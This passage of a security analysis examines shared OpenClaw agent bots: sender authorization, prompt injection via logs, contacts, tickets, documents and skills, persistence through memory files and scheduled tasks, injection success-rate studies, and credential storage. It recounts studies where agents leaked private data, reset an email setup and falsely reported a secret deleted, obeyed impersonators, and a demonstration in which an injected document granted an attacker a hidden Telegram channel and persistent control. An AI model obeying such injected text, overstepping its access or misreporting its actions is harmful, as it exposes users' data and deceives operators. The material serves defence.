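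OpenClaw's documentation calls the same risk "delegated tool authority". Any allowed sender can trigger any tool call that the bot's policy permits, including commands that send secrets out of the company. According to the documentation, a shared bot is acceptable if all its users are inside the same trust boundary, such as one company team, and the bot does only business work.

That condition holds exactly when every action in B is also in S, so that B ∩ S equals B and the bot gives the sender nothing new. For a whole team, B must contain only actions that every member may take. If all ten engineers have access to the same 12 repositories, a token for those 12 gives none of them extra repositories. If the team then adds a contractor who may see only three, the token can safely cover at most those three. Team membership is a rough substitute for this test, and it can fail, as the example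 of the junior engineer shows. Alternatively, the bot can use each sender's own credentials.

OpenClaw has two features that take the sender into account after the first check. The first lets an operator set which tools each sender in a channel can use, and so deny the junior engineer the shell. The shell counts as one tool, so she gets either everything the bot's account can do with it or nothing. The second links a Slack account to an OpenClaw user profile. The gateway then checks the user's role before each privileged action, so a linked administrator can have the bot assign a session to her, but an ordinary member who makes the same request is refused. This is a B ∩ S check, but it only covers actions inside OpenClaw. The gateway has no record of who may read which repository on GitHub.

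### Why separate sessions don't solve it

Operators can give each person who writes to the bot a separate session, which OpenClaw recommends when several people send the bot direct messages. One engineer's conversation then stays out of the context for another engineer's request, so the bot is less likely to repeat something the first engineer told it in private.

The separation applies only to the text the model reads. Commands from every session still run under the same account, with access to the same files and tokens, so B is the same in all of them. OpenClaw's documentation says that session identifiers are for routing messages and are not proof of permission.

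Even the privacy benefit is incomplete, because OpenClaw stores transcripts on disk. Unless a sandbox or file permissions prevent it, a command run from the junior engineer's session could read the transcript of her manager's session.

The maintainers are unlikely to patch any of this. They say they usually close reports about missing per-user authorization between sessions without action, because the product never offered it. For people who don't trust each other, they recommend separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally on separate hosts.

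### Six agents and twenty researchers

A language model could in principle make up for the missing check by refusing orders that the sender has no right to give. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens in practice.

The team ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with an email account, stored files, a Discord connection and unrestricted shell access. Some also had administrator rights. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's instructions named its owner. Other people, whom the team calls non-owners, could reach the agent through Discord and email. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

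A non-owner asked the agents Doug and Mira to list directories, create and transfer files, and run other commands on their machines. The agents carried out most of these requests, even those that served no purpose for their owner. When another non-owner asked Doug to arrange a meeting with the owner, Doug refused but disclosed the owner's private email address.

Some of the requests exposed other people's data. A researcher complained to Ash about a lost email, said the matter was urgent, and asked for a table of all messages since the day before. Ash returned 124 records and then, on request, the text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. In another test, the researchers placed a social security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox of Jarvis's owner. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the social security number when asked for it directly, but when asked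 for the whole email, it supplied everything, including the number.

Other requests did damage. A non-owner told Ash a secret by email and then wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so it proposed resetting its entire email setup, and did so after she confirmed twice. The owner had to reinstall the email setup. Ash reported the secret deleted, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

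In a different case, Ash had published researchers' names without asking, and one of them used this to demand more and more in compensation. Ash removed names from its memory files but refused to delete its whole memory file. It also agreed to leave the Discord server, but a single message from the owner made it stay.

Non-owners could also use up the owner's resources. One instructed Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other, which they did for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill model use). Another asked Doug and Mira to keep a record of every conversation with her, then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB until the mail server stopped working.

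The impersonation test most resembles the display-name flaws. A researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already talked, Ash noticed that the user ID hadn't changed and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. The researcher then got it to delete its memory and configuration files, change its name and reassign administrative access. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash send a defamatory message about an invented person to its entire mailing list.

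In another attack, a non-owner persuaded Ash to keep a link to a set of rules that the non-owner could edit, and later added new rules and a list of banned members. When reminded to check the rules, Ash tried to talk Flux into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the Discord server when asked to enforce the bans. The remaining two of the paper's eleven main cases have little to do with authority. In one, Kimi's provider cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects, and in the other, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers.

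The paper describes five further cases in which the researchers' attacks failed, at least in part:

- An agent refused to spread a malicious announcement to other agents. The researcher tried encoded text, instructions inside an image, fake configuration commands and more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags.
- An agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address, whether the researcher presented it as a challenge, an experiment or a harmless exercise.
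- Jarvis refused to edit stored emails directly on disk. It had already disclosed their contents to the same person.
- Doug and Mira ignored an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost his accounts to an impostor. They checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled.
- Doug refused to move a file for a non-owner and Mira agreed. The two agents later compared notes on Discord, and Mira then undertook to refuse such requests from her.

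The agents mostly refused requests that looked like attacks but carried out those that looked like work. Requests outside the sender's rights usually look like work, so a model is a poor substitute for a B ∩ S check. A directory listing can be harmless or a leak depending on who asks for it, and the agents had no reliable information about who was asking.

This pattern comes from a small number of attempts, and the study can't show how often these failures would happen. Shapira and colleagues set out to prove that the failures exist, which takes only one example of each. They didn't record every failed attempt, and several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The two models can't be compared because they ran on different Discord servers and faced different attacks. The agents had more freedom than a careful operator would give them, and the software was an early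 version with faulty scheduling.

For a team with an allowlist, the study's most important limitation is that the researchers deliberately let non-owners talk to the agents. A gateway that accepted only the owner's user ID would have rejected most of the Discord requests, including those from the account with the borrowed name. An allowlist that includes colleagues would still accept their requests, and in the hypothetical company ten people can give the bot orders, though only one of them set it up.

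## What else the model reads and loads

An allowlist of ten engineers controls who can start a job, but it doesn't restrict the text the bot reads during the job. People who aren't on the list write most of that text.

Suppose one of the ten engineers at the hypothetical company asks the bot to look into a customer's complaint about failed logins. Her request passes every check. The bot may then read the Slack thread, the support ticket, the server's log and several files in the repository, and she may not have written any of them.

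| What the model reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Thread history and quoted messages | All 45 channel members, including the five guests |
| A support ticket and its attachments | Any customer |
| A server log | Anyone who can send the server a request, because logs often record what visitors send |
| A linked web page | Whoever controls the page |
| Repository files | The company's developers and the authors of any outside code it uses |
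| An installed skill | The skill's publisher |
| The bot's memory files | The bot, which may be copying from any of the sources above |

The model may also read logs, which are easy to overlook. GitLab's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) explains that OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.13 copied parts of incoming requests into the gateway's log without cleaning or shortening them, even if the client never finished connecting. A stranger who could reach the gateway could therefore leave text that the bot might read when someone next asked it to troubleshoot. Eye Security, a security company quoted in The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026), expected this to distort the bot's troubleshooting or leak data rather than give an attacker immediate control of the machine.

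### Why a model can follow text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it should only read, can be direct or indirect. In a direct attack, the attacker sends the text to the bot. In an indirect attack, the attacker puts it in a document, web page or other item the bot will read for someone else. This second attacker doesn't need permission to message the bot, so the sender checks don't help.

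A conventional program keeps its code separate from its users' data. Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) explains that a language model lacks this separation because its input combines instructions and data. Labels can mark where each part of the input came from, and training can make a model more likely to follow some parts than others. Neither guarantees which parts the model will follow, and no conventional program checks which ones it followed.

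A rule to ignore every instruction in the material wouldn't work either. An engineer who asks the bot to install a package wants it to follow the installation steps in the package's documentation, which a stranger wrote. The bot has to decide which strangers' instructions to follow, and the right choice often depends on what the engineer would have wanted. Trend Micro points out that the risk applies to any agent whose planning depends on a language model, so it also applies to OpenHands, Goose and the other bots.

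OpenClaw tries to reduce the risk of prompt injection by marking outside content. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the gateway puts boundary markers and a source label around text from sources such as attached documents. It also removes the special character sequences that some open models use to separate system instructions from user messages. Some self-hosted model servers would treat such a sequence as genuine even if it came from a web page, so the page could pass off its own text as a system instruction. Removing the sequences prevents this, but the model can still follow an instruction written in ordinary language inside the markers.

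The Russian magazine Xakep (2026) reports that the security company Imperva found in tests that OpenClaw passed the names in shared contacts to the model without marking them as untrusted. When Imperva's researchers put an instruction in a contact's name, which apps such as WhatsApp cut short on the screen, Gemini 3.1 Pro downloaded and ran a script from a remote server. A similar attack through an image failed. Since version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw has passed contact details and shared locations to the model separately, as untrusted metadata.

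An ordinary email can also trick an agent without any hidden text. Xakep also reports on a test by Varonis, another security company, which connected an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy to Gmail, Google Workspace and invented company data. An email that claimed to come from a manager asked for urgent access to a test environment because of an outage. Pinchy found the Amazon cloud keys, database details and server logins and sent them. It also exported the customer database for someone who said they needed it for a presentation. But it recognised a fake sign-in app and a gift-card scam. GPT-5.4 was more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both failed when the email looked like ordinary office work. The agents in the two-week Discord study, *Agents of Chaos*, had the same weakness.

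### Who can start a job and whose words the bot sees

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* distinguishes trigger authorization, which decides who can start a job, from context visibility, which decides what additional chat text reaches the model. This text includes thread history, quoted messages and the message that a sender is replying to. Operators control it with a setting called `contextVisibility`, which has three values:

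- `all`, the default, keeps the additional text as the gateway received it.
- `allowlist` keeps only text from people whom the active allowlists permit.
- `allowlist_quote` works like `allowlist` but also keeps one message that the sender explicitly quotes.

By default, a guest in the hypothetical channel can't start a job but can still influence one. In a thread about the failing login test, the guest could post a false explanation and a command that supposedly fixes the test, then wait for an engineer to mention the bot. With `allowlist`, the gateway would remove the guest's reply before it reached the model.

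The stricter setting makes the bot less useful. If a guest reports a real bug and an engineer writes "please fix this" underneath, the bot no longer receives the report. `allowlist_quote` is a reasonable compromise for this team because the engineer can still pass the report to the bot by quoting it, and she has at least had a chance to read it first.

The `contextVisibility` filter relies on the sender lists, so if the operator has listed only the channel and no users, it presumably filters out nobody. If an engineer pastes a customer's email into the chat, the email counts as her own message. The filter also covers only the chat, not the tickets, logs, web pages and repository files that the bot opens with its tools.

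### An office document that opened a second chat channel

In February 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack of this kind. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* starts with an employee who installs OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 on a workstation and connects it to the company's Slack and Google Workspace using OpenClaw's own documented features.

The attacker supplies a document with ordinary business text at the top and an injection further down. When the bot processes the document for the employee, the injection leads it to add a Telegram bot the attacker has already registered as a new chat channel, with the attacker's account on the allowlist. The attacker then receives a message confirming the connection and can start giving OpenClaw orders. The sender check still works, but it accepts these orders because the attacker is now a permitted sender.

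The company would have trouble noticing the attack, because the attacker's messages go through Telegram, where the Slack administrator doesn't see them, and the employee's own connection can stay in place. In the demonstration, the researchers used the Telegram connection to list files on the employee's desktop, copy their contents to an outside server and delete the files.

The researchers then made sure they would keep their access even if the Telegram channel was removed. OpenClaw loads a file called SOUL.md, which describes the bot's character and limits, into the context of every interaction. The researchers had the bot create a scheduled task in Windows that edited SOUL.md every two minutes, so that the bot kept fetching new instructions from a server they controlled. Finally, they had it install a conventional remote-control program, after which uninstalling OpenClaw would no longer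 have ended the attacker's access.

Zenity withheld the injection text and didn't report how many attempts it took, so the demonstration proves that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants Like OpenClaw* describes another attack on OpenClaw that starts with a web page, so the problem isn't limited to documents or Google's services.

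OpenClaw has since restricted the step that added the channel. GitLab's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026) describes a flaw in the tool the model uses to change the gateway's configuration. A model influenced by an injection could use the flaw to make lasting changes to protected settings, including the sandbox policy and the gateway's authentication. A second advisory, which OSV reproduces, attributes a similar flaw to a list of forbidden settings that the developers kept by hand and didn't update as quickly as new settings appeared. Version 2026.4.23 instead allows only changes on a short list. According to OpenClaw, these concern prompts, the choice of model and when the bot responds to mentions.

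A new Telegram channel doesn't fit any of those categories, so the configuration tool should now refuse to add one. But the configuration is stored in a file on disk, and if the bot's commands run outside a sandbox under the gateway's own account, they can presumably edit that file directly.

### How one injection can affect later jobs

OpenClaw loads workspace files into the context, including AGENTS.md for standing instructions, MEMORY.md for long-term memory and USER.md for facts about the user. If an injection gets into one of these files, the gateway can load it again in later sessions, where it appears among the bot's own instructions without the markers that surround outside material.

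In the hypothetical company, a customer's ticket might contain a sentence asking the bot to remember that database backups go to an outside address. The bot reads the ticket on Monday and adds the sentence to its memory. On Thursday, a different engineer, who has never seen the ticket, makes a legitimate request for a backup, and the bot may send it to the attacker.

Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* adds that an attacker could split an instruction into pieces that each look harmless and enter the bot's memory at different times. A filter that examines one item at a time would be unlikely to stop any of them. The bot could also store only a link, as Ash did in the Discord study, and whoever controls the linked page could change the instructions later.

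Schedules can start jobs without a message from anyone. OpenClaw's `cron` tool lets the model create jobs that continue after the original conversation ends. The gateway also has a regular run called a heartbeat. According to Terra Security, during this run the gateway reads a workspace file called HEARTBEAT.md and carries out the tasks listed there as if a user had asked for them, although nobody on the allowlist sent them. OpenClaw's documentation recommends denying the configuration and `cron` tools to any agent that handles untrusted content.

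### How often injection works

Published success rates range from zero to more than 90%, mainly because the tests count different things.

The largest test was a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen scenarios involved coding agents, with the injection in places such as code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. In 32 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal it. In seven others, only the action counted, and in the remaining two, only the answer.

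Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2%) succeeded, but that total includes drafts that participants abandoned. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted for judging, 12.8% succeeded. A patient attacker who can practise on a copy of the bot may come closer to that rate.

In other respects the competition favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The models were also from 2025, and most ran without extended reasoning.

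Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, tested OpenClaw itself, focusing on attacks that persist. They used a language model to generate office tasks, matching attacks, and the files or websites needed to run them. The tests had two stages of 150 cases each. In the first, they measured whether outside text could get an instruction into one of the bot's persistent files or get a malicious skill installed. In the second, they put the instruction in the file themselves and measured whether the bot later did something harmful.

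| Model in OpenClaw | Attack reaches a lasting file or skill | Planted instruction causes harm later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| Average | 65.7% | 69.2% |

SOUL.md was the easiest text file to poison, and instructions planted in AGENTS.md were the most likely to cause harm.

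These rates are high partly because Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked once against OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the first 1,500 attacks they generated, 20.1% of first-stage attempts and 46.1% of second-stage attempts passed that test. The table therefore shows how well these successful attacks transfer to other models. Even against DeepSeek, about a fifth of the first-stage attacks failed when repeated, which suggests the outcome varies from run to run.

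Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.0% of the time in the competition and 62.0% of the time in the first stage of *AutoRedClaw*. The selection of attacks explains some of the difference. The attacker's goal probably matters too, since adding a line to a notes file looks more innocent than most of the actions in the competition. An operator who chose Sonnet 4.5 because of the 1.0% would be relying on a competition that didn't measure memory poisoning.

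The software around the model also made a large difference. SeClaw, a security-oriented agent, reduced the average success rate of first-stage attacks to 13.0%, but it completed only 52.8% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 78.5% for OpenClaw. Nvidia's NemoClaw averaged 56.2%, not far below OpenClaw's attack success rate. The coding agents were also vulnerable. First-stage attacks succeeded in 65.0% of cases against Codex and 26.7% against Claude Code, though each ran on a different model.

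Earlier evaluations of OpenClaw support only rougher conclusions. Wang and colleagues' 205 cases covered misuse in general, so their percentages aren't injection rates. In their tests, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini carried out 71.4% of the reconnaissance tasks, such as listing accounts and services, but none of the data theft tasks. Tencent's QClaw carried out 80% of the data theft tasks. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* mentions a developer's test with a tool called ZeroLeaks, in which 91% of injections succeeded, but it doesn't explain what counted as success.

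Tasks that involve reading documents can be vulnerable too. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents for industrial jobs such as customs classification, and 65.1% of 3,000 trials succeeded. Attacks that falsified the result worked best, succeeding 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task, while attempts to extract data succeeded 61% to 71% of the time. An attacker could similarly mislead a coding bot into reporting that a vulnerable package is safe, and nobody would see a suspicious command.

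The best result for the defence comes from a public challenge described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval let anyone email his OpenClaw bot, Fiu, to try to obtain the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails. If the emails had been independent and equally good attacks, zero successes in 6,000 would put the success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence.

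But Fiu had an easier job than a team's coding bot. Its instructions were not to reply to emails, so an attacker had to overcome that rule as well as the one about secrets. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the messages were probably part of a security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it more suspicious of later emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval began processing each one separately. And Fiu didn't have to act on what strangers wrote, unlike a bot that fixes bugs reported in customers' tickets.

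Newer models may do better or worse than these figures, and some developers now have outsiders test for injection before release. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model by the company Reflection, describes an injection evaluation and a public bug bounty, both by Gray Swan, which also ran the competition. Such results are most useful to an operator if the test used the same model, similar tools and a similar task.

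### What a few percent means for a busy bot

A low success rate per attack can still add up. Let p be the chance that one hostile item succeeds and h the number of hostile items the bot reads. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^h

If the hypothetical bot reads 300 messages, tickets, log excerpts and files a day, and 1% of them are hostile, it reads three hostile items a day, or 60 in a month of 20 working days. The table uses the lowest, overall and highest rates from the competition, rounding the overall rate to 3%.

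| Success rate per hostile item | At least one success in a day | At least one success in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 3% | 8.7% | 84% |
| 8.5% | 23% | 99.5% |

The share of hostile items is the least certain number here, because no study cited above measured it for team bots. A bot that reads only the team's own code may not read a hostile item for months, while one that reads public bug reports could read many in a day once someone attacks it. Multiplying the success rate by all 300 items would overstate the number of successful attacks, because harmless items can't succeed as attacks.

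The independence assumption is also doubtful. If an attacker sends the same text 60 times and the model resists it once, it will probably resist most of the copies, so the monthly risk would be lower than the table suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure can push the risk above the table's figure. OpenClaw's documentation cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt to them. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families, so an attacker may not need to develop a new strategy for each bot.

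Model choice still matters a lot. In the table, moving from 8.5% to 0.5% reduces the monthly risk of losing the staging password from near certainty to 26%. But that is still too high for most teams, and with persistent memory a single successful attack may be enough.

### Skills as a second way in

An attacker can put text in a skill that the operator then chooses to install, instead of waiting for the bot to read a poisoned ticket. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into a description that helps the bot decide when to use it, instructions for the task, and supporting files such as scripts. The instructions become part of the bot's context, and the scripts run with the same rights as the bot's commands. OpenClaw's documentation therefore tells operators to treat skill folders as trusted code.

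Anyone can publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, subject to moderation. Li and colleagues report that malicious skills there have presented credential theft and malware as routine setup steps. A bot may well follow these steps, because new skills often need setup.

The two most prominent counts of bad skills measure different problems. According to Wang, Ba and colleagues, Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, such as a script that handles passwords carelessly, so this doesn't mean a quarter of the skills were malicious. The total also covers agent skills in general, not just those on ClawHub.

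Snyk's February 2026 study, which Li and colleagues cite, reports in its title prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. One skill can contain several payloads, so a payload count isn't a count of malicious skills. But 1,467 is also 36% of roughly 4,000, so the two figures may describe the same group of skills, in which case many of the "malicious payloads" could be skills with a flaw. Neither study shows how many operators installed the skills it counted, which would matter more for a team's risk.

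ClawHub now automatically scans skills for malicious scripts and programs, according to Terra Security, and OpenClaw marks content that comes from outside. Terra considers both defenses effective against the classic attacks, but describes a way around them through the bot's workspace, where files such as HEARTBEAT.md can give the bot tasks. This attack requires neither outside text nor a skill that is malicious when installed.

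OpenClaw also scans plugins for dangerous code before installing them and, by default, blocks installation if the scan finds a critical problem. Plugins run inside the gateway's process, so a bad one can do at least as much damage as a bad skill. As of May 2026, the same rules covered software that the gateway installs for a skill. The documentation described downloads from ClawHub as a separate procedure, however, so the plugin scan may not have checked a downloaded skill.

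Scans have two further limits. A plain-English instruction to run a harmful command first may not look like malicious code to a scanner. A scan also checks only the version of the skill that exists when it runs. OpenClaw watches skill files for changes and can load a new version on the bot's next turn, so anyone who can edit the folder, including the bot itself, can change a skill after it has passed.

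An ordinary injection can also try to install a skill. This was the least successful first-stage attack against almost all the agents that Li and colleagues tested, because the bot had to find the package, sometimes download it, and put it in the right folder, whereas poisoning a text file takes a single edit.

### Whether injection alone is a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers usually close a report without action if the attack relies only on prompt injection, according to the project's *Security trust model*. To count as a vulnerability, the attack must also bypass a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. A report that only shows the model reading messages from people who aren't on the allowlist doesn't qualify either, because the operator can change the context-visibility setting.

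The maintainers argue that a model can always be manipulated, so operators should design the deployment to limit what a manipulated model can do. A developer can fix a missing check in the gateway and test the fix, but no change to OpenClaw's code will make GPT-5.4 immune to manipulation. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, every version of every agent would be permanently vulnerable, and operators could no longer use the advisories to decide which update to install.

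The maintainers do act when an injection bypasses a restriction that the software was supposed to enforce. They issued advisories for the configuration tool because the model could change settings reserved for the operator. They rated one of these flaws medium and called it a "model-to-operator guard bypass". They also fixed the log flaw and the unmarked contact names, although both could cause harm only if the model followed the injected text.

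Zenity agrees that its attack needed no software vulnerability, but sees that as evidence of a design flaw. The bot processed the document in the same context as the employee's requests, and the default settings had no firm rule to stop what followed. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attack methods, lists direct and indirect prompt injection and changes to an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations. Its catalogue covers what attackers do, whether or not they break a documented boundary.

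The maintainers' rule works less well with OpenClaw's defaults. By default, a trusted single-operator installation runs commands on the host without approval or a sandbox. An injection that runs a harmful command there hasn't bypassed either protection, because neither was in use. The least protected installations can therefore suffer the most damage without a vulnerability by the project's definition.

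The rule is reasonable for deciding which reports need a patch, but it's a poor guide to risk. An operator who installs every update and finds no open advisories has fixed the known errors in OpenClaw's code, but a customer's ticket can still lead the bot to run a command that nobody on the team wanted.

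## What the bot can reach once it acts

The damage an unwanted command can do depends on what the bot's account can read and change, and on which other systems the passwords and keys stored there give access to.

### The operating-system account

At the hypothetical company, the bot could run under a dedicated account, an engineer's account, or root, the account that can do anything on a Linux machine. Under a dedicated account, a command can read the bot's files and anything else on the machine that every user can read. Under the engineer's account, it can also read her SSH keys, which she uses to log in to other servers, and use programs she has already signed in to.

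Root can also read the files of every other account, install programs that run at startup, change the firewall and erase logs. On a virtual machine that runs only the bot, root may not add much to what a thief can steal, because the most valuable secrets already belong to the bot's account. Root access mostly makes an intruder harder to notice and remove.

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends a dedicated account on shared machines, with file permissions that let only that account read the gateway's data. These permissions keep out the machine's other users but not the bot's commands, which run under the gateway's account unless the operator moves them elsewhere. The page also recommends full-disk encryption, which protects the data if the disk is stolen but not while the machine is running with the disk unlocked.

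### Files and environment variables

A single command can print a file or copy a whole folder. Another can list the environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often use them to store keys they don't want in their code.

OpenClaw advises operators to keep secrets out of prompts and supply them through the gateway's environment or configuration. This keeps a secret out of the model's context at first, but commands on the host inherit values from the gateway's environment. If a command prints a secret, the secret enters the context and probably the transcript.

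Many projects also keep environment variables in a text file called `.env`. The gateway ignores any model-provider keys and gateway settings in a workspace's `.env` file, because otherwise a repository copied from a stranger could switch the bot to the stranger's model account. This rule only affects what the gateway loads, so a shell command can still print the file.

### Chat, code and databases

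The hypothetical virtual machine holds two Slack tokens, a key for the model provider, a GitHub token and the staging password. Each gives access to something outside the machine.

A command with the Slack bot token can read channel history and post as the bot. A false message from the bot could be more convincing than one from a stranger, because the team is used to following its links.

A bot can read some conversations even without the shell. In May 2026, OpenClaw by default limited its session tools, which let an agent look up conversations, to the current session and any that the agent had started. OpenClaw's *Release notes* warn that an agent with these tools can now read and search other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts, unless the operator sets a narrower limit. A team that upgraded without changing its settings may therefore have given its bot access to more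 conversations.

With the GitHub token, a command can copy all 30 repositories and their history, which may include passwords that developers have since removed from the code. If the token also permits changes to a repository's main branch, a command can change the product itself at the many companies that automatically build and release whatever reaches that branch. Requiring a second person to review each change would prevent this, as long as the bot's token can't override the requirement.

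If the company filled the staging database with a copy of real customer records, the staging password is enough to steal them.

### Internal addresses, browsers and paired devices

The virtual machine can probably connect to addresses that outsiders can't, such as a build server or an administration page that has no password because only colleagues were supposed to reach it. On many cloud machines, an internal address also issues temporary credentials for whatever cloud role the operator assigned to the machine.

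By default, OpenClaw's browser tool blocks private and internal addresses, but the shell can still connect to them.

If the bot's browser is already signed in to an account, the model can use that account without knowing the password. OpenClaw gives the agent a separate browser profile by default and warns against using a personal one. It can also attach to an existing Chrome session, which lets the agent act as the person who signed in.

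A bot can also reach other machines through pairing. OpenClaw calls a paired device a node, and if an engineer pairs her Mac, the gateway can run commands on it. She approves the device once, and the Mac's default settings don't ask her to approve each command. If the bot reads a ticket containing malicious instructions on the virtual machine, it could therefore run a command on her Mac. She can set stricter rules on the Mac or remove the pairing.

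### Why a short tool list isn't enough

Removing most of the bot's tools may not reduce these risks much if the shell remains, because the bot can use the shell to do most of what the removed tools did.

| Restriction | What a command on the host can still do |
|---|---|
| File tools work only inside the workspace | Read or change any file the account can |
| No browser or web tools | Download a page or upload a file |
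| No messaging tool | Post to Slack with a token from the configuration file |
| No configuration tool | Edit the configuration file |

OpenClaw's example of a read-only agent has no access to the shell or to the tools for writing, editing and browsing. A coding bot needs the shell to run tests, so its operator has to restrict the commands it can run or the environment in which they run.

The same applies to other coding bots. Shortening the tool list makes accidents less likely by giving the model fewer ways to do something unexpected, but it doesn't stop an injected command that uses the shell directly.

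### Where OpenClaw keeps credentials and transcripts

OpenClaw keeps most of its data in a folder called `.openclaw` in the home directory of the gateway's account. As of September 2026, the main locations were:

| Location | Contents |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | Settings and allowlists, often with gateway tokens, chat tokens or model keys |
| `credentials/` | Some chat logins, such as WhatsApp's, and lists of approved senders |
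| `state/openclaw.sqlite` | Sign-in tokens for outside tools, and the shared secret store |
| Each agent's `openclaw-agent.sqlite` | Model sign-ins, sessions and transcripts |
| Each agent's `codex-home/` | The account, settings and conversations of OpenAI's Codex |
| Each agent's `sessions/` | Transcripts from older versions |
| `sandboxes/` | Copies of files that sandboxed commands read or wrote |

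Slack tokens can be stored in `openclaw.json` or in environment variables. OpenClaw accepts them as plain text, and the operator has to choose a safer method for each credential.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated OpenClaw's earlier storage in unencrypted JSON files a critical threat and recommended using the operating system's keychain instead. Help Net Security reports that version 2.0 moved sessions and transcripts into SQLite, a database format that keeps everything in one file. Any program with permission to read that file can still open it. The old transcripts can also remain as archives, so an operator who wants to delete a conversation may have to check both the database and the archives.

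Transcripts can hold secrets too, such as the staging password that the hypothetical bot read while diagnosing the failed login test. OpenClaw now always redacts logs and transcripts, whereas in May 2026 operators could turn redaction off. But redaction works by recognising patterns, and an ordinary-looking password may not match any. Operators can add their own patterns and delete old transcripts.

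Credentials can also end up outside the folder. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, OpenClaw's macOS app put the gateway's token and password in the control panel's web address. The panel then saved the token in the browser's storage, where scripts on the page could read it. The advisory links to release 2026.3.7 for the fix.

### Protected storage

Since release 2026.2.26, OpenClaw has had commands for moving secrets out of its configuration. The operator replaces a key with a SecretRef, a reference to the real value's location, which can be an environment variable, a separate file or a program such as 1Password, Bitwarden or Vault. The gateway fetches the value when it starts and keeps it in memory.

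A SecretRef protects a key only if no readable copy of the key remains. OpenClaw warns that an agent with file or shell tools can read any plain-text copy left on disk, even if the gateway hides the value everywhere else. An audit command searches the usual files for such copies, but backups and old copies of the configuration need separate attention. Some sign-in tokens can't use SecretRefs because they change automatically.

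The gateway also needs a way to open the password manager. With Bitwarden, the gateway service has an access token, and a command that obtained it could probably fetch the same secrets.

OpenClaw has since added its own secret store, with two kinds of entry. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes the first kind, protected secrets, as write-only, meaning that neither the control panel nor the command line will display a secret after an operator saves it. The second kind, agent-readable values, is for commands that need them. OpenClaw adds these values as plain text to the environment of commands on the gateway's machine, so the bot can print them, save them or send them elsewhere.

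The secret store's interface is write-only, but OpenClaw stated in September 2026 that the stored values were not encrypted on disk and relied on file permissions for protection. A command run on the host under the gateway's account could therefore presumably read a protected secret directly from the database file.

An optional proxy lets a command use a protected secret without receiving it. Suppose the operator stores the GitHub token this way and permits its use only with GitHub's address. The bot's command receives a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token only in requests to GitHub. If an injected command tries to send the placeholder to an attacker's server, the proxy refuses the request, and if the command bypasses the proxy, the attacker receives only the placeholder.

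The proxy is off by default and has some important limits:

- A command can still misuse the token at GitHub, where it works on all 30 repositories.
- If a permitted service repeats the token in its reply, the bot can read it there.
- The operator can also restrict which other sites commands may contact, but a command can ignore the proxy and connect directly.
- Sandboxed commands can't use these secrets at all.

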